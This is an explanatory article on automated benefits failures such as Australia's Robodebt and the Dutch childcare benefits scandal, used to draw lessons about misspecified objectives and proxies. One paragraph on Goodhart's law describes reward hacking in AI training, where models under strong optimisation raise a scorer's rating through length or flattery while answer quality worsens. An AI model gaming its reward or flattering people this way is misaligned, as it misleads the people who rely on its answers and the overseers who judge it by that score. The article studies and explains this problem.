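# Lessons from automated public benefits failures for specifying AI objectives

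## How do automated benefits systems make decisions?

A public benefit is money or a service, such as unemployment pay, help with childcare costs or a paid carer at home, that a government provides to people who meet certain conditions. An automated benefits system is software that decides, or largely decides, who gets a benefit, how much they get, or who must repay it. Governments have used such software for decades, partly to save money and partly because a computer applies the same rule the same way every time.

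Between about 2005 and 2026, several of these systems did serious harm. In Australia, the Netherlands and the US state of Michigan, governments relied on them to accuse people of fraud they had not committed or bill them for money they did not owe. In Arkansas, Idaho and South Africa, governments used them to cut care or refuse grants to people who were entitled to them, without alleging fraud. The cases matter to people who work on AI because courts and inquiries have documented in unusual detail what can happen when an institution gives a system the wrong objective and the people affected cannot correct the result.

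Suppose a town pays a heating grant of 100 each month to every household with an income below 1,000 that month. Mara, who cleans offices and works irregular hours, applies for it.

### One claim from application to appeal

The World Bank (2025) divides benefits delivery into four phases: assess, enroll, provide and manage. Most disputes arise in the last phase, so it is more useful here to divide delivery into application, verification, payment, later checks, debt recovery and appeal.

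Mara starts with an online form, and software may already help her fill it in. *AI and the Future of Social Protection in OECD Countries* (OECD, 2025) reports that Finland's Social Insurance Institution runs two chatbots that help people find the right benefit and complete the application. But the form also limits what Mara can tell the office, since any fact without a field is lost. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter in an online textbook on fairness and machine learning, describes an assessment for a state-provided caregiver that asked about foot problems. The assessor recorded none because the person was an amputee.

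Next, the office has to check that Mara's income was below 1,000. It can ask her for payslips, or its software can look up her earnings in another agency's records. Adams, writing for the OECD, reports that agencies increasingly link their databases to assess eligibility automatically, adjust benefits and in some cases enrol people who never applied. The OECD's *Effective use of AI in Social Security* gives examples from Catalonia, Germany and Finland of newer tools that also read and sort documents. Comparing two sets of records about the same person is called data matching. A mismatch may mean that Mara misreported her earnings, that her employer filed late, or that the two databases cover different periods.

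Payment was the first stage to be automated and is the least controversial, because computers are good at calculating a rate from a formula in legislation. But the code still has to be updated when the law changes. In August 2025 Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, reported on software that had cancelled people's income support without any consideration of their circumstances. The International Ombudsman Institute's *Automation* summarises the problem as a failure to update the system after the law changed.

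Months or years later, the office may check whether it paid Mara correctly. It rarely has the staff to check everyone, so software often selects the cases. During the pandemic, Canada used a machine-learning model to predict what would happen if officers recalculated old unemployment insurance claims, which let it sort the backlog and reduce the number needing an officer's review. South Korea's health insurer uses a similar approach to direct investigators to healthcare facilities with a high probability of fraudulent claims. Problems start when an agency treats a flag as a finding instead of a reason to investigate.

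If the office concludes that it overpaid Mara, it sends her a bill. Software can calculate the debt, issue the notice and pass the account to a collector without an official reading the file. An Australian scheme known as Robodebt calculated some debts from averaged tax data. Under the scheme, the government pursued about 381,000 people for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. Those figures come from *Accountability and justice*, an Australian Senate committee report.

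Mara can then appeal. Countries rely on different kinds of appeal. Australia relies most heavily on merits review, in which a tribunal remakes the decision on the facts rather than only checking whether it was legal (Carney, 2026, *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*). Software seldom decides the appeal, but it affects the information Mara can use in it. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) distinguishes explanation, an account of why a decision came out as it did, from contestation, the ability to challenge whether it was correct. A person who learns that her risk score was 0.73 has an explanation of sorts, but she still cannot verify the score, test what would change it, or produce evidence against it. From here on, contestability means the practical ability of an affected person to learn of a decision, challenge it and have it corrected.

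Sources differ on how much of this a computer must do before the decision counts as automated. Carney counts only systems that effectively replace human decision-making, not those that merely aid it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making* (2025), a guide for Australian agencies, also counts software that recommends a decision, gives a preliminary assessment or automates part of the fact-finding. This broader view seems more useful for benefits, because a fact can settle a case before any official sees it. If a data match records Mara's income as 1,200, the official who applies the limit of 1,000 has nothing left to decide. The definition above includes the words "or largely settles" to cover such cases.

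### Fixed rules, allocation formulas and risk scores

The heating grant as described so far follows a fixed rule that pays 100 if income is below 1,000 and nothing otherwise. Lawmakers or officials write the rule, and programmers turn it into code. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* lists several ways this can go wrong. Programmers can mistranslate the policy, or the software can have bugs. If the policy is too vague to code, programmers fill the gaps with their own judgment and end up making policy without authorisation. A fixed rule also cannot account for a relevant fact that nobody anticipated, whereas a human official could have used discretion.

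An allocation formula determines how much a person gets. Suppose the town wants to pay more to homes that need more heat. An assessor visits Mara and awards two points for a child under five, three for lung disease and one for each leaking window, and the software converts her total into a monthly amount. Households can lose money without being suspected of anything. If the town lowers the weight on lung disease, every household with lung disease loses money on the same day, even though no one's health has improved. The town might also fix its total budget first and then adjust the weights until the payments fit. The formula would then be dividing up a fixed sum, although it would still appear to measure need.

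A risk score ranks claims by their estimated chance of error or fraud, so that the office can choose whom to investigate. Many risk scores come from machine learning, in which a computer derives the weights from past examples instead of taking them from a person. To build one, the town would collect old claims, mark which were overpaid, and have the computer find the features that best predict the mark. Somebody has to decide what counts as overpaid, and the textbook chapter warns that decision makers tend to settle on whatever data they can easily get. If the town recorded a claim as overpaid whenever the claimant failed to answer a letter, the model will learn to predict who does not answer letters. A risk score on its own does not determine whether Mara is entitled to her grant. At best, a high score takes up some of an honest claimant's time, but it does her much more harm if the office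 stops her payments while it investigates.

Programmes often combine these methods. The Dutch tax authority, for instance, applied harsh recovery rules to parents and used a machine-learned score to select some of them for scrutiny.

Several of the worst failures used simple rules and no machine learning. Robodebt relied on data matching and averaging, and Michigan's system used fixed rules to spot discrepancies. Safeguards that apply only to machine learning would have missed some of the largest failures on record. The Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* points out that the practice is older than AI and need not involve it. Modern AI still plays a fairly small role in benefits administration. The OECD finds that agencies use it mainly for client support, back-office tasks and fraud detection, and that many of these projects are small trials.

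### Objectives, proxies and the two ways to wrong a claimant

An objective is what a system or programme is told to achieve and is judged by, whether it appears in code, a budget or a performance target. The law behind the heating grant implies that the objective is to pay 100 to every household that qualifies and to nobody else. The office cannot directly measure how well it is doing this because it does not know everyone's true income. It therefore uses a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the objective. One obvious possibility is the amount of money recovered from overpaid claimants.

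Suppose the office reviews 100 old claims, ten of which it overpaid by 100 each. It could get payslips from employers for all 100, identify the ten and recover 1,000. Or it could write to all 100 claimants, tell them to prove what they earned in a particular month two years ago, and bill 100 to each person who can't. If the ten overpaid claimants pay, along with 30 others who owed nothing but no longer have the payslip, the office recovers 4,000. The letters are four times as good as the payslips if the office measures money recovered, but worse if it measures correct accounts, because only 70 of the 100 end up correct instead of all of them.

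A stated objective is misspecified when it differs from what its authors or the law require. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the same problem in AI training, gives a more precise test: a proxy *P* is misspecified when it fails to rank the options in the same order as the true objective *V*. Here, *P*(letters) = 4,000 is greater than *P*(payslips) = 1,000, but *V*(letters) = 70 is less than *V*(payslips) = 100, so the proxy is misspecified. A proxy that ranked the options correctly would pass this test even if its numbers were otherwise meaningless.

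*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) cites a taxonomy by Pan and colleagues that divides proxy failures into misweighting, ontological and scope errors, all of which are easy to find in a benefits office. Misweighting means tracking the right things in the wrong proportions, for example by counting wrongful bills but giving them almost no weight against recoveries. An ontological error replaces the intended concept with a different one, as when the office records an unanswered letter as an overpayment. A scope error comes from measuring too small a part of the world, as when the office counts this year's recoveries but ignores the refunds it must make after next year's appeals.

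Officials may choose a harmful measure because it matches what they want, not because they misjudged it. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* makes this point using a well-known American algorithm that selected patients for extra care. The developers had the algorithm predict healthcare costs, which underestimated the needs of black patients because less money was spent on their care. The usual explanation is that cost was a bad proxy for health, but the health system may have wanted to cut costs, in which case the target matched its goal and the goal itself was the problem. The same may be true of any benefits programme that promises savings. Misspecification, as defined here, therefore includes a gap between the objective and the law, because a minister who sincerely wants the 4,000 has still set the office an unlawful task.

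The 30 people who paid money they did not owe were falsely accused. A false accusation, which statisticians would call a false positive, is a finding of fraud or debt against someone who committed no fraud or owes nothing. The other error, wrongful denial, means refusing, cutting or stopping a benefit that the person is entitled to. It would happen to Mara if the tax database still listed a job she had left and the office turned her down. An office can easily overlook both errors because its accounts record the wrongful bill as revenue and the wrongful refusal as a saving, so a manager who looks only at the money will see both as improvements.

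The main difference between the letters and the payslips is who carries the burden of proof, the duty to produce the evidence that settles a disputed fact. When the office obtains payslips, it carries that burden, and if it finds no evidence, there is no debt. The letters move the burden to Mara. If her old employer has closed and she has thrown the payslip away, the debt stands, although nobody has shown that she owes it. Carney lists a reversal of this kind among the legal faults of Robodebt. In software, the difference can come down to one default setting that determines what happens to a case when the evidence is missing.

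### Goodhart's law

The heating office's problem is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart: a measure stops measuring well when people use it as a target. Before managers rewarded recoveries, the figure was a reasonable guide to how many overpayments the office had found, because finding overpayments was the only way to recover money. Once managers reward the figure, staff look for easier ways to raise it, and billing people who have lost their payslips is easier than investigating. According to *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026), researchers studying this problem in AI agree that the gap between proxy and goal widens as the pressure to optimise grows, and that the gap comes from the proxy, not from anyone's intent. The gap can therefore appear at the heating office even if nobody there is malicious.

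AI safety researchers study these gaps because developers train AI models on proxies. Nobody can write "helpful and truthful" as a formula, so developers train a model to score highly on a stand-in, such as a second model that predicts human ratings. Wang and colleagues find that higher scores tend to go with better answers early in training. Stronger optimisation then tends to push the model towards unusual outputs that the scorer rates unreliably, and superficial features such as length or flattery start to raise the score. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises this way while the quality it should track gets worse. More capable models are better at finding flaws in the scorer, so the problem does not go away as models improve.

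Most of the software in these cases did not optimise anything, which limits the comparison with trained models. The pressure came from budgets and savings targets, which ministers and managers acted on. The cases are therefore better evidence about how institutions choose objectives and respond to wrong results than about how a trained model will behave.

### The main cases

Counts of the people affected vary by source, even for Robodebt, the best documented case. *Accountability and justice* puts the number at about 433,000. Carney, citing the later Royal Commission (a formal public inquiry), gives 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people. The table uses the Royal Commission's figure. The details of Robodebt's end come from the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* and SBS's *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever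 class action settlement approved* (2026). The numbers for the other cases are order-of-magnitude estimates.

| Case | Years | Type of system | People affected | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia | 2015–2019 | Fixed rules (data matching and income averaging) | About 526,000 | Federal Court found it unlawful in late 2019; a judge approved a further A$475 million for about 125,000 claimants in June 2026 |
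| Childcare benefits, Netherlands | 2005–2019 | Fixed recovery rules, plus a machine-learned risk score | Tens of thousands of families | The government resigned in January 2021 and set up a compensation scheme |
| Unemployment insurance, Michigan (US) | 2013–2015 | Fixed rules | Tens of thousands | The state stopped making fraud findings by software alone and later settled a class action |
| Home care hours, Arkansas (US) | 2016–2018 | Allocation formula | Thousands | A state court blocked the formula in 2018 and the state replaced it |
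| Disability care budgets, Idaho (US) | 2011–2016 | Allocation formula | Thousands | A federal court ruled in 2016 that the state's method violated due process |
| Social relief grant, South Africa | From 2020 | Fixed rules (database and bank-account checks) | Millions refused, an unknown share of them wrongly | The High Court ruled against key parts of the scheme in January 2025 |

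## How did Robodebt create debts that people did not owe?

Australia pays unemployment, student and parenting benefits every fortnight, and the amount depends on what the person earned in that fortnight. People on these benefits report their earnings to Centrelink, the benefits office (part of the Department of Human Services at the time of Robodebt). Their employers report those earnings to the Australian Taxation Office, usually as a single total for the year. Robodebt compared the two records. The tax record showed how much someone had earned but little about when.

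### From a yearly total to a fortnightly debt

The scheme began with 866,857 possible overpayments from the three financial years starting in mid-2010, cases where Centrelink's records did not match the tax office's. According to the Royal Commission's report, parts of which appear in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, the department asked each person to go online and explain the mismatch. If they did not respond, could not explain it, or accepted the tax office's figure, the software divided the total income the employer had reported evenly among the fortnights under review and recalculated the person's benefit as if they had earned that average every fortnight. Whenever the result was lower than the amount Centrelink had paid, the difference became a debt.

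In the simplest case, the software divided a year's income evenly across 26 fortnights. Often it used employment dates supplied by the employer, which gave a better answer if the dates were right, but the department acted on them without checking. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) is the National Anti-Corruption Commission's report on six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. It says the basic fault was that the scheme did not properly allow for people who, while on benefits, earned less in a fortnight than one 26th of their yearly income.

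Suppose a benefit lets people earn A$100 a fortnight without any reduction, then falls by 50 cents for every further dollar. Tom earns A$1,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights of the tax year and claims no benefits. He then loses his job and spends the remaining 13 fortnights on benefits, correctly reporting that he earns nothing. His employer tells the tax office that he earned A$13,000. Robodebt's software divides this by 26 and treats Tom as having earned A$500 in every fortnight. It calculates that Centrelink overpaid him by 0.5 × (500 − 100) = A$200 in each fortnight on benefits, and bills him for 13 × 200 = A$2,600 that he does not owe.

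Another example is Jess, who earned A$500 in every fortnight of the same year. She also claimed benefits for the last 13 fortnights and reported zero earnings, but her reports were false.

| | Tom | Jess |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly income in the tax record | A$13,000 | A$13,000 |
| Income reported per fortnight on benefits | A$0 | A$0 |
| Actual income per fortnight on benefits | A$0 | A$500 |
| Averaged income per fortnight | A$500 | A$500 |
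| Debt according to the software | A$2,600 | A$2,600 |
| True debt | A$0 | A$2,600 |

The software had only the first two rows, which are identical for Tom and Jess. No software, however sophisticated, could have told them apart without more evidence, such as a payslip.

Deanna Amato, who later brought the test case against the scheme, was in roughly Tom's position. She told the Royal Commission that she had worked full-time for the first six months of a financial year and then stopped to study. She claimed Austudy, a student payment, only for the second half, but the software spread her wages over the whole year. Students were especially likely to be affected because the Australian tax year begins in July and the academic year usually begins around January.

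### How many people had steady earnings?

Averaging is accurate for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. In work for the Royal Commission, the social policy scholar Peter Whiteford examined how common such stable income was, and he summarised the results in The Conversation. His analysis used government data on people who received benefits from 2010–11 to 2018–19, and covered the payments that accounted for about 91 per cent of those under review. Among recipients who had any income, fewer than 3 per cent of those on youth payments had stable income across the year. The share was around 5 per cent for people on Austudy or Newstart, the main unemployment payment, and 5 to 10 per cent for people on parenting payments.

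These figures measure how often the assumption was false, not how often the debts were wrong. Someone whose pay varied by A$5 a fortnight would not have had stable income, but an average would have described their income well enough. But among people with varying income, more than 90 per cent had periods when it differed from their average by over A$100 a fortnight, and more than 80 per cent had periods when it differed by over A$200. Many people were also on benefits for only part of the year. In 2015–16, about 783,000 people were on Newstart when the year began, 500,000 joined during the year and 325,000 left.

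The department had more direct evidence before the scheme started. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) describes a 2014 analysis in which officials compared debts calculated by averaging with debts calculated by hand and found that just over 95 per cent differed. Some of the people assessed may still have owed money, but the department knew that its method almost always gave the wrong figure. A 2015 pilot then suggested that 60 per cent of the planned reviews would end in an averaged, and therefore probably inaccurate, debt.

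Officials had used averaging before Robodebt, and it was not always unlawful. They used it rarely, usually with the person's agreement and other evidence that the person's income had been regular. A yearly total does not show how much someone earned each fortnight, but the person can supply that information by confirming, for example, that they earned A$500 every fortnight. Robodebt used the same calculation without requiring this confirmation.

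### How the proposal got past the lawyers

The idea came from the department's compliance branch, which was under pressure to handle more cases. In June 2014 the branch proposed using averages much more widely and wrote that legislation was no barrier. It relied on a section of the Social Security Act that permits averaging in certain circumstances, but the Royal Commission called this "a complete misunderstanding" of the section's effect.

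A second department, Social Services, was responsible for benefits policy and law. Its lawyers advised in late 2014 that a debt calculated this way "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". The policy advice was also negative.

The government wanted savings. Scott Morrison became Minister for Social Services in December 2014 and the next month promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". The Federal Court judgment *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026) quotes the Royal Commission's finding that ministers and officials often mentioned honest mistakes together with fraud. According to the Commission's evidence, there was very little welfare fraud, but a department that expects to find many cheats has less reason to worry about how it identifies them.

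References to the legal problem gradually disappeared from the paperwork, although the problem remained. In January 2015, after Social Services had objected, Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, removed the words "smoothing", "averaging" and "apportioning" from a draft brief to ministers, along with a reference to the need for new legislation. Social Services got a warning about legislation restored, and Morrison signed that version on 20 February. By 3 March, the proposal being prepared for Cabinet stated that no legislation was needed and, falsely, that the way the government assessed income would not change. Cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee approved it on 25 March.

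The Royal Commission found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled, because he knew about the earlier warning and did not ask why it had vanished. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later investigated whether anyone's conduct was corrupt. It found that Withnell had engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading Social Services officials during the drafting, and that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had done so by misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It found that the other four people, including Morrison, had not engaged in corrupt conduct. It referred nobody for prosecution because it did not have enough admissible evidence to prove an offence.

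### What the government counted as success

The budget package that contained Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt itself. Officials saw hundreds of thousands of mismatches in past years and wrongly assumed that there was a comparable amount of debt left to collect. As Tom's case shows, a mismatch does not prove that someone owes a debt. The department had also already reviewed about 20,000 mismatched files for each of those years, and the Royal Commission thought that those reviews had probably recovered most of the real overpayments.

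The forecast therefore overestimated both the number of debts and their average size, and the scheme could never have achieved the projected savings. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme referred to their "unreality". One of its 57 recommendations was that agencies document the assumptions behind such forecasts and give them to the finance department for testing (Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, 2023).

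Once the scheme was running, senior managers judged it by the number of reviews completed and the amount saved. As at the heating office, a false debt like Tom's improved the figures, so managers could report success to the minister while their own staff were warning them about wrong debts. According to the Royal Commission, the 2016 briefings to the minister left those warnings out.

### Who had to check, and who had to prove

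Under the old process, a compliance officer looked at the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, used a legal power to demand pay details from the employer. This took time, so the department reviewed only about 20,000 files a year. The forecast savings depended on removing most of that work. The legal magazine LSJ reports that by Christmas 2016 the department was sending more than 20,000 notices a week.

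*The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (Murray, Cheong and Paterson, 2023) quotes the Royal Commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts" during the main automated phase. An officer reviewing the debts could have caught other errors besides inaccurate income averages. In January 2017, a Centrelink employee told a journalist that the software counted the same income twice when it misidentified an employer, and included income that should not have affected the benefit. The employee also said that officers could not check the results against evidence recipients had already provided. The government publicly dismissed these claims, but the department had to introduce a manual check, which the Royal Commission took as tacit confirmation that some of the concerns were valid.

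With the officer gone, the department left recipients to supply the missing evidence. Tom would have had to show what he earned in particular fortnights up to five years earlier, although nobody had warned him at the time that he might need to. Murray and colleagues argue that this made many of the debts effectively impossible to contest, since a person without payslips had no evidence to offer. The department still had the power to ask employers for it. But the branch's 2014 proposal had promoted averaging partly because it would reduce the burden on third parties, presumably employers, and asking them would have removed that benefit.

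Officials later defended averaging as a "last resort" that they used only when the person had not provided anything better. An agency does need some way to deal with people who ignore its letters, and some of those people will have been overpaid, as Jess was. But Tom's failure to reply did not show what he earned in a given fortnight. If the department could not find that out from him or his employer, it had no evidence of a debt.

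The department often added a 10 per cent penalty, which would have raised Tom's bill to A$2,860. By law, it could do this only after finding that the person had failed to report a change in income. Internal legal advisers seem to have assumed that any debt produced by averaging showed such a failure. The department would thus have treated the same guess about Tom's income as proof both that he owed money and that he had broken the rules.

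### Collecting the money

People still on benefits had 28 days to agree to a repayment plan before the department began deducting money from their payments. People who had left benefits could face a private debt collector. The department could also order the tax office to hand over their refunds, or a bank their savings, and its systems generated the vast majority of these orders automatically. It could stop people with unpaid debts from leaving the country, and the Royal Commission heard from people affected by this threat.

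Some people took out loans, used credit cards or drew down their retirement savings to pay debts they did not owe, according to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare*. The harm extended beyond people who paid. The Royal Commission concluded that the scheme made many people feel like criminals and traumatised them "on the off-chance they might owe money".

The Commission also reported that a number of people who had received these debts died by suicide. It did not give a total, and a death after a debt notice does not by itself prove that the debt caused it. The Commission criticised the departments because individual deaths may have led them to review individual cases but never to properly review the scheme. The later court settlement allows people who were close to someone who died to claim compensation for a psychiatric illness if the debt materially contributed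 to the death. Beach accepted this new category because there were many documented cases of deaths connected to Robodebt debts.

### How the scheme ended

The scheme's problems were public by early 2017, and the Royal Commission thought the government should have abandoned or drastically revised it then. Instead, the department paused it to make some improvements. The department resumed the scheme after the Ombudsman, whom officials had misled about the legal advice, reported that it was operating lawfully. It also continued the scheme despite a series of tribunal rulings against averaging.

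In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, said that aspects of averaging did not comply with social security law. The government conceded the case, and the Federal Court made its order in *Amato v Commonwealth* on 27 November. Carney explains that the department had no evidence that could prove the debts, which made the decisions legally "irrational". A court could reach that conclusion without working out what each person had earned. Even Jess's debt, although the amount happened to be correct, would have been unlawful if the department had relied only on an average.

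The government then cancelled all debts that relied wholly or partly on averaging. According to Carney, it had to repay or write off A$1.751 billion for 794,000 false debts. It had already collected about A$746 million of this, which it had to refund.

Refunds did not compensate people for the time they had spent without the money or for the harm the debts had caused. A class action, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth*, sought more. In June 2021 the Federal Court approved a settlement of A$112 million, which also stopped the government from pursuing invalid debts against certain class members (Human Rights Law Centre, *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*). The judge, Bernard Murphy, called Robodebt a "shameful chapter" in the administration of social security. He was not convinced that the government had known from the start that the scheme was unlawful, and remarked that a stuff-up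 is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy (The New Daily, *‘Shameful chapter’*, 2021).

The Royal Commission made that view harder to hold by publishing thousands of documents that the class action's lawyers had never seen. Two members of the class asked to reopen the settlement so they could argue misfeasance in public office. This means roughly that officials knew they were acting unlawfully, or were recklessly indifferent to it, and knew or did not care that people would suffer. The parties settled before a trial, so no court has decided whether officials did this. But Beach, who approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026, thought the case was stronger for the period from 2017 onwards, when the problems were obvious but the scheme continued.

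The new settlement provides A$475 million in compensation, plus up to A$73.5 million for legal and administrative costs. Most people can choose either a fixed payment (A$1,000 or A$1,750) or an individual assessment of their losses. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, fixed payments are expected to run from October 2026 to March 2027, and individually assessed payments are expected to start in mid-2028, nearly nine years after the scheme ended.

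Robodebt also lost money. The government spent about A$971 million running, suspending and unwinding it. After subtracting what the scheme gained, the net cost was about A$565 million, according to the Royal Commission's report, which Shorten, the responsible minister, quoted in 2023 (*Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP*). The 2026 settlement would take the loss to about A$1.1 billion. Murray and colleagues point out that the loss became visible only because affected people and their advocates fought for years. Had they given up, the government would have kept several hundred million dollars of invalid repayments and could have kept counting them as savings.

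Carney instead gives a total of A$2.4 billion, which appears to be the sum of the cancelled debts and the two settlements. This larger figure is a reasonable measure of how much the government had to give up, but it includes around A$1 billion that the government demanded and never received.

### Why the number of victims varies

Published counts range from a little over 100,000 people to well over 600,000, mostly because they measure different groups.

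| Count | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 866,857 | Mismatches in the first three years of data, before the department had raised any debts |
| About 648,000 people | Members of the class action in 2021 |
| 526,000 people | People with one or more of the 794,000 false debts in the Royal Commission's count |
| About 433,000 people | People against whom the government asserted A$1.763 billion in unlawful debts, according to Beach |
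| About 381,000 people | People from whom the government recovered money |
| About 125,000 people | People who registered for the 2026 settlement |

The class action covered more people than had averaged debts because it included people who received a letter, supplied their real earnings and then got a debt based on those earnings. Those people receive nothing under the new settlement. Sources also confuse the number of people with the number of debts. LSJ refers to about 430,000 debts, which is close to Beach's count of people. The gap between 433,000 and 526,000 people is harder to explain, but probably reflects differences in which debts each source included.

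These figures don't show how many people, like Tom, owed nothing. The settlement has a separate category for people whose averaged debt the department later recalculated from other evidence, and who turned out to owe at least as much as they had paid. Their averaged debts were still unlawful, but they had received too much, as Jess had, so the number of people who owed nothing must be lower than the headline count.

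## Why did the Dutch tax authority treat parents as fraudsters?

Since 2005 the Netherlands has paid a childcare benefit to parents who work or study. It covers part of the cost of registered childcare, and parents pay the rest, known as the personal contribution. The tax authority's benefits department pays the benefit in advance and calculates the final amount after the year ends. Unlike Robodebt, which often created debts from an average alone, the department usually started from a real gap in a parent's paperwork, but it demanded far more money than the gap accounted for.

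*Unprecedented injustice* (2020) is the fullest account of what went wrong. It is the report of a Dutch House of Representatives committee that questioned ministers and senior officials under oath. The government resigned a month after the report came out.

### How small errors became large debts

The benefit is larger for parents with lower incomes. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the benefit repays up to 96 per cent of childcare costs for a low-income household and a third for a high-income one. Suppose Lotte and Bram each spend €15,000 a year on childcare. Lotte earns little, so she receives €14,400 and pays €600 herself. Bram earns much more, so he receives about €5,000 and pays the other €10,000.

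Now suppose Lotte can prove that she paid only €500 of her €600. The amount she has to repay depends on the rule the department uses:

| Rule | Lotte repays |
|---|---|
| Recalculate the benefit from the costs she can prove (96 per cent of €14,900) | €96 |
| Reclaim only the missing contribution | €100 |
| Cut the benefit by the missing share of the contribution (one sixth) | €2,400 |
| Reclaim the whole benefit | €14,400 |

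For about ten years the department used the last rule, which became known as "all or nothing". If Bram had the same €100 gap, he would owe about €5,000. The rule therefore harmed low-income parents most, even if they made no more mistakes than anyone else. Until 2011 the department also sometimes checked claims up to five years late because its software was so poor, and by then a parent could have repeated the mistake several times.

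The law did not explicitly require the tax authority to treat parents this way. In 2009 the authority suspected fraud at several childminding agencies, including De Appelbloesem, where parents paid little or no contribution. It asked the State Advocate, the government's lawyer, whether it could set these parents' benefit at zero. The Advocate recommended a lower benefit based on each parent's circumstances, but called the stricter reading of the law "arguable". The authority chose the stricter reading because it believed it was dealing with fraudsters, and the highest administrative court let it stand. The authority then applied the rule to parents who had made administrative errors, such as leaving out a signature.

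Several people tried to soften the rule. In October 2012, officials warned Frans Weekers, the junior finance minister, that the De Appelbloesem parents faced repayments close to a normal annual salary. Weekers wanted to reclaim only the unpaid contributions, but agreed to full recovery after a court ruling that December. In 2014, tax officials again proposed reclaiming only the unpaid contributions. Officials at the Ministry of Social Affairs, which was responsible for childcare policy, did not want to change the rule, and it stayed in force until late 2019.

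Hans Blokpoel, a senior manager at the tax authority, told the committee that the rule had been "a major headache". Income tax staff would first ask whether a mistake was deliberate, and would usually just correct it. The 2005 benefits law also had no hardship clause, which would have let officials depart from the rules in extreme cases. The Council of State, which advises the government on legislation, had recommended one, but the cabinet rejected it, in effect because the department had so many benefits to pay that it needed to work like a machine.

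### Anti-fraud work that had to pay for itself

In spring 2013 Dutch media reported that a gang had brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names. The gang had claimed housing and healthcare benefits, not the childcare benefit. But the case embarrassed the government, and Weekers told the department's staff to tackle fraud more vigorously.

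Later that year the finance ministry prepared what it called a business case. The department would receive €25 million a year for extra checks, including €16.5 million from the Ministry of Social Affairs' childcare budget. It would have to earn the money back every year by reducing the benefits it awarded incorrectly. The department used the money to add the equivalent of about 100 full-time staff.

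The sum was small compared with the childcare budget, which had been about €2.5 billion a few years earlier. But managers ran the department on this basis until 2019. The department itself decided which awards were incorrect, so a wrongful refusal would look like a saving, as at the heating office.

To meet the target, the department also moved staff in late 2018 from handling parents' objections, where mistakes could be corrected, to carrying out checks. As a result, on her second day in the job, a new director had to postpone decisions on 1,950 objections by six weeks. This is the clearest evidence that the business case harmed parents.

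Gerard Blankestijn, the previous director, defended the arrangement. He said the savings came from ordinary work, such as refusing people who did not live in the Netherlands, and that "fraud business case" was a poor name for it. Much of the money may well have come from correct refusals. But a department that has to find another €25 million every year has a reason to keep looking for savings even when there are fewer to find.

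The business case may help explain why the all-or-nothing rule lasted. If recoveries counted towards the target, reclaiming €14,400 from Lotte would have contributed 150 times as much as reclaiming €96. The business case cannot explain why the department adopted the rule, because the rule came four years earlier.

### What the 80/20 approach assumed

In August 2013 the tax authority set up a team, known by its Dutch initials as CAF, to find people who organised large-scale fraud. In childcare, this usually meant investigating agencies. There was a reasonable case for this, since agencies often helped parents apply and a dishonest one could produce many false claims. The team could not stop anyone's benefit, but it could pass its suspicions to the benefits department. Until mid-2016 the department often responded by telling all of an agency's clients that their payments would stop on a certain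 date unless they first proved their entitlement, which required many documents.

In February 2014 Blokpoel told the tax authority's anti-fraud managers that 80 per cent of the clients in the team's cases were "bad" and 20 per cent "good". This became known as the 80/20 approach. The figures were assumed rather than measured. It is unclear whether "bad" meant that a client had cheated or only that their claim contained an error.

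The assumption worked as a fraud prior, the share of people assumed to be cheating before anyone considers evidence about an individual. If Lotte's agency came under suspicion, officials would assume she was probably in the wrong, even though all they knew about her was which agency she used. The team's weekly reports show that its case workers thought it unlikely that parents were acting in good faith or could show that their applications were in order.

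Blokpoel told the committee that he had meant the figures as a warning that innocent parents would suffer along with guilty ones. Peter Veld, the head of the tax authority, accepted the approach anyway. The managers agreed to tell politicians about the problem, but the Dutch House of Representatives found no evidence that they did. That same month, the managers made it easier to stop a benefit by requiring only reasonable doubt instead of serious doubt.

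The best-known case, CAF 11, concerned an agency called Dadim. The municipal health service had raised concerns about it in 2011, and the team visited childminders in late 2013. On 10 April 2014 the department decided to stop the benefits of about 302 parents. The team inspected the agency only in late May. After discussions with criminal investigators and prosecutors, it concluded that there was no evidence of fraud there, but the department kept pursuing the parents. It could reclaim several years of benefits because of a single missing document.

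Errors were easy to find because record-keeping was poor across the sector. A separate project at the Ministry of Social Affairs aimed to close bad childminding agencies by cutting off their income, which meant stopping payments to parents whose records contained errors. Officials knew from the start that most agencies had faulty contracts and that about 80 per cent had no timesheets. Checking the clients of almost any agency would therefore turn up many errors, and anyone who treated errors as fraud would conclude that the suspicion had been right.

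### Malice, gross negligence and the loss of payment plans

A parent who could not repay a debt at once could ask for a personal payment plan. The tax authority would set a monthly amount she could afford, and she could stop paying after two years. For another three years, it could still deduct the remaining debt from her benefits and tax refunds. If Lotte could afford €50 a month, she would pay €1,200 in instalments.

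The tax authority refused such a plan if it thought the debt probably resulted from malice or gross negligence. Lotte would then have to repay the full €14,400 in 24 instalments of €600. If she fell behind, the authority could seize her car or force the sale of her home, usually with no time limit on recovery. Parents with this label could also be shut out of debt counselling.

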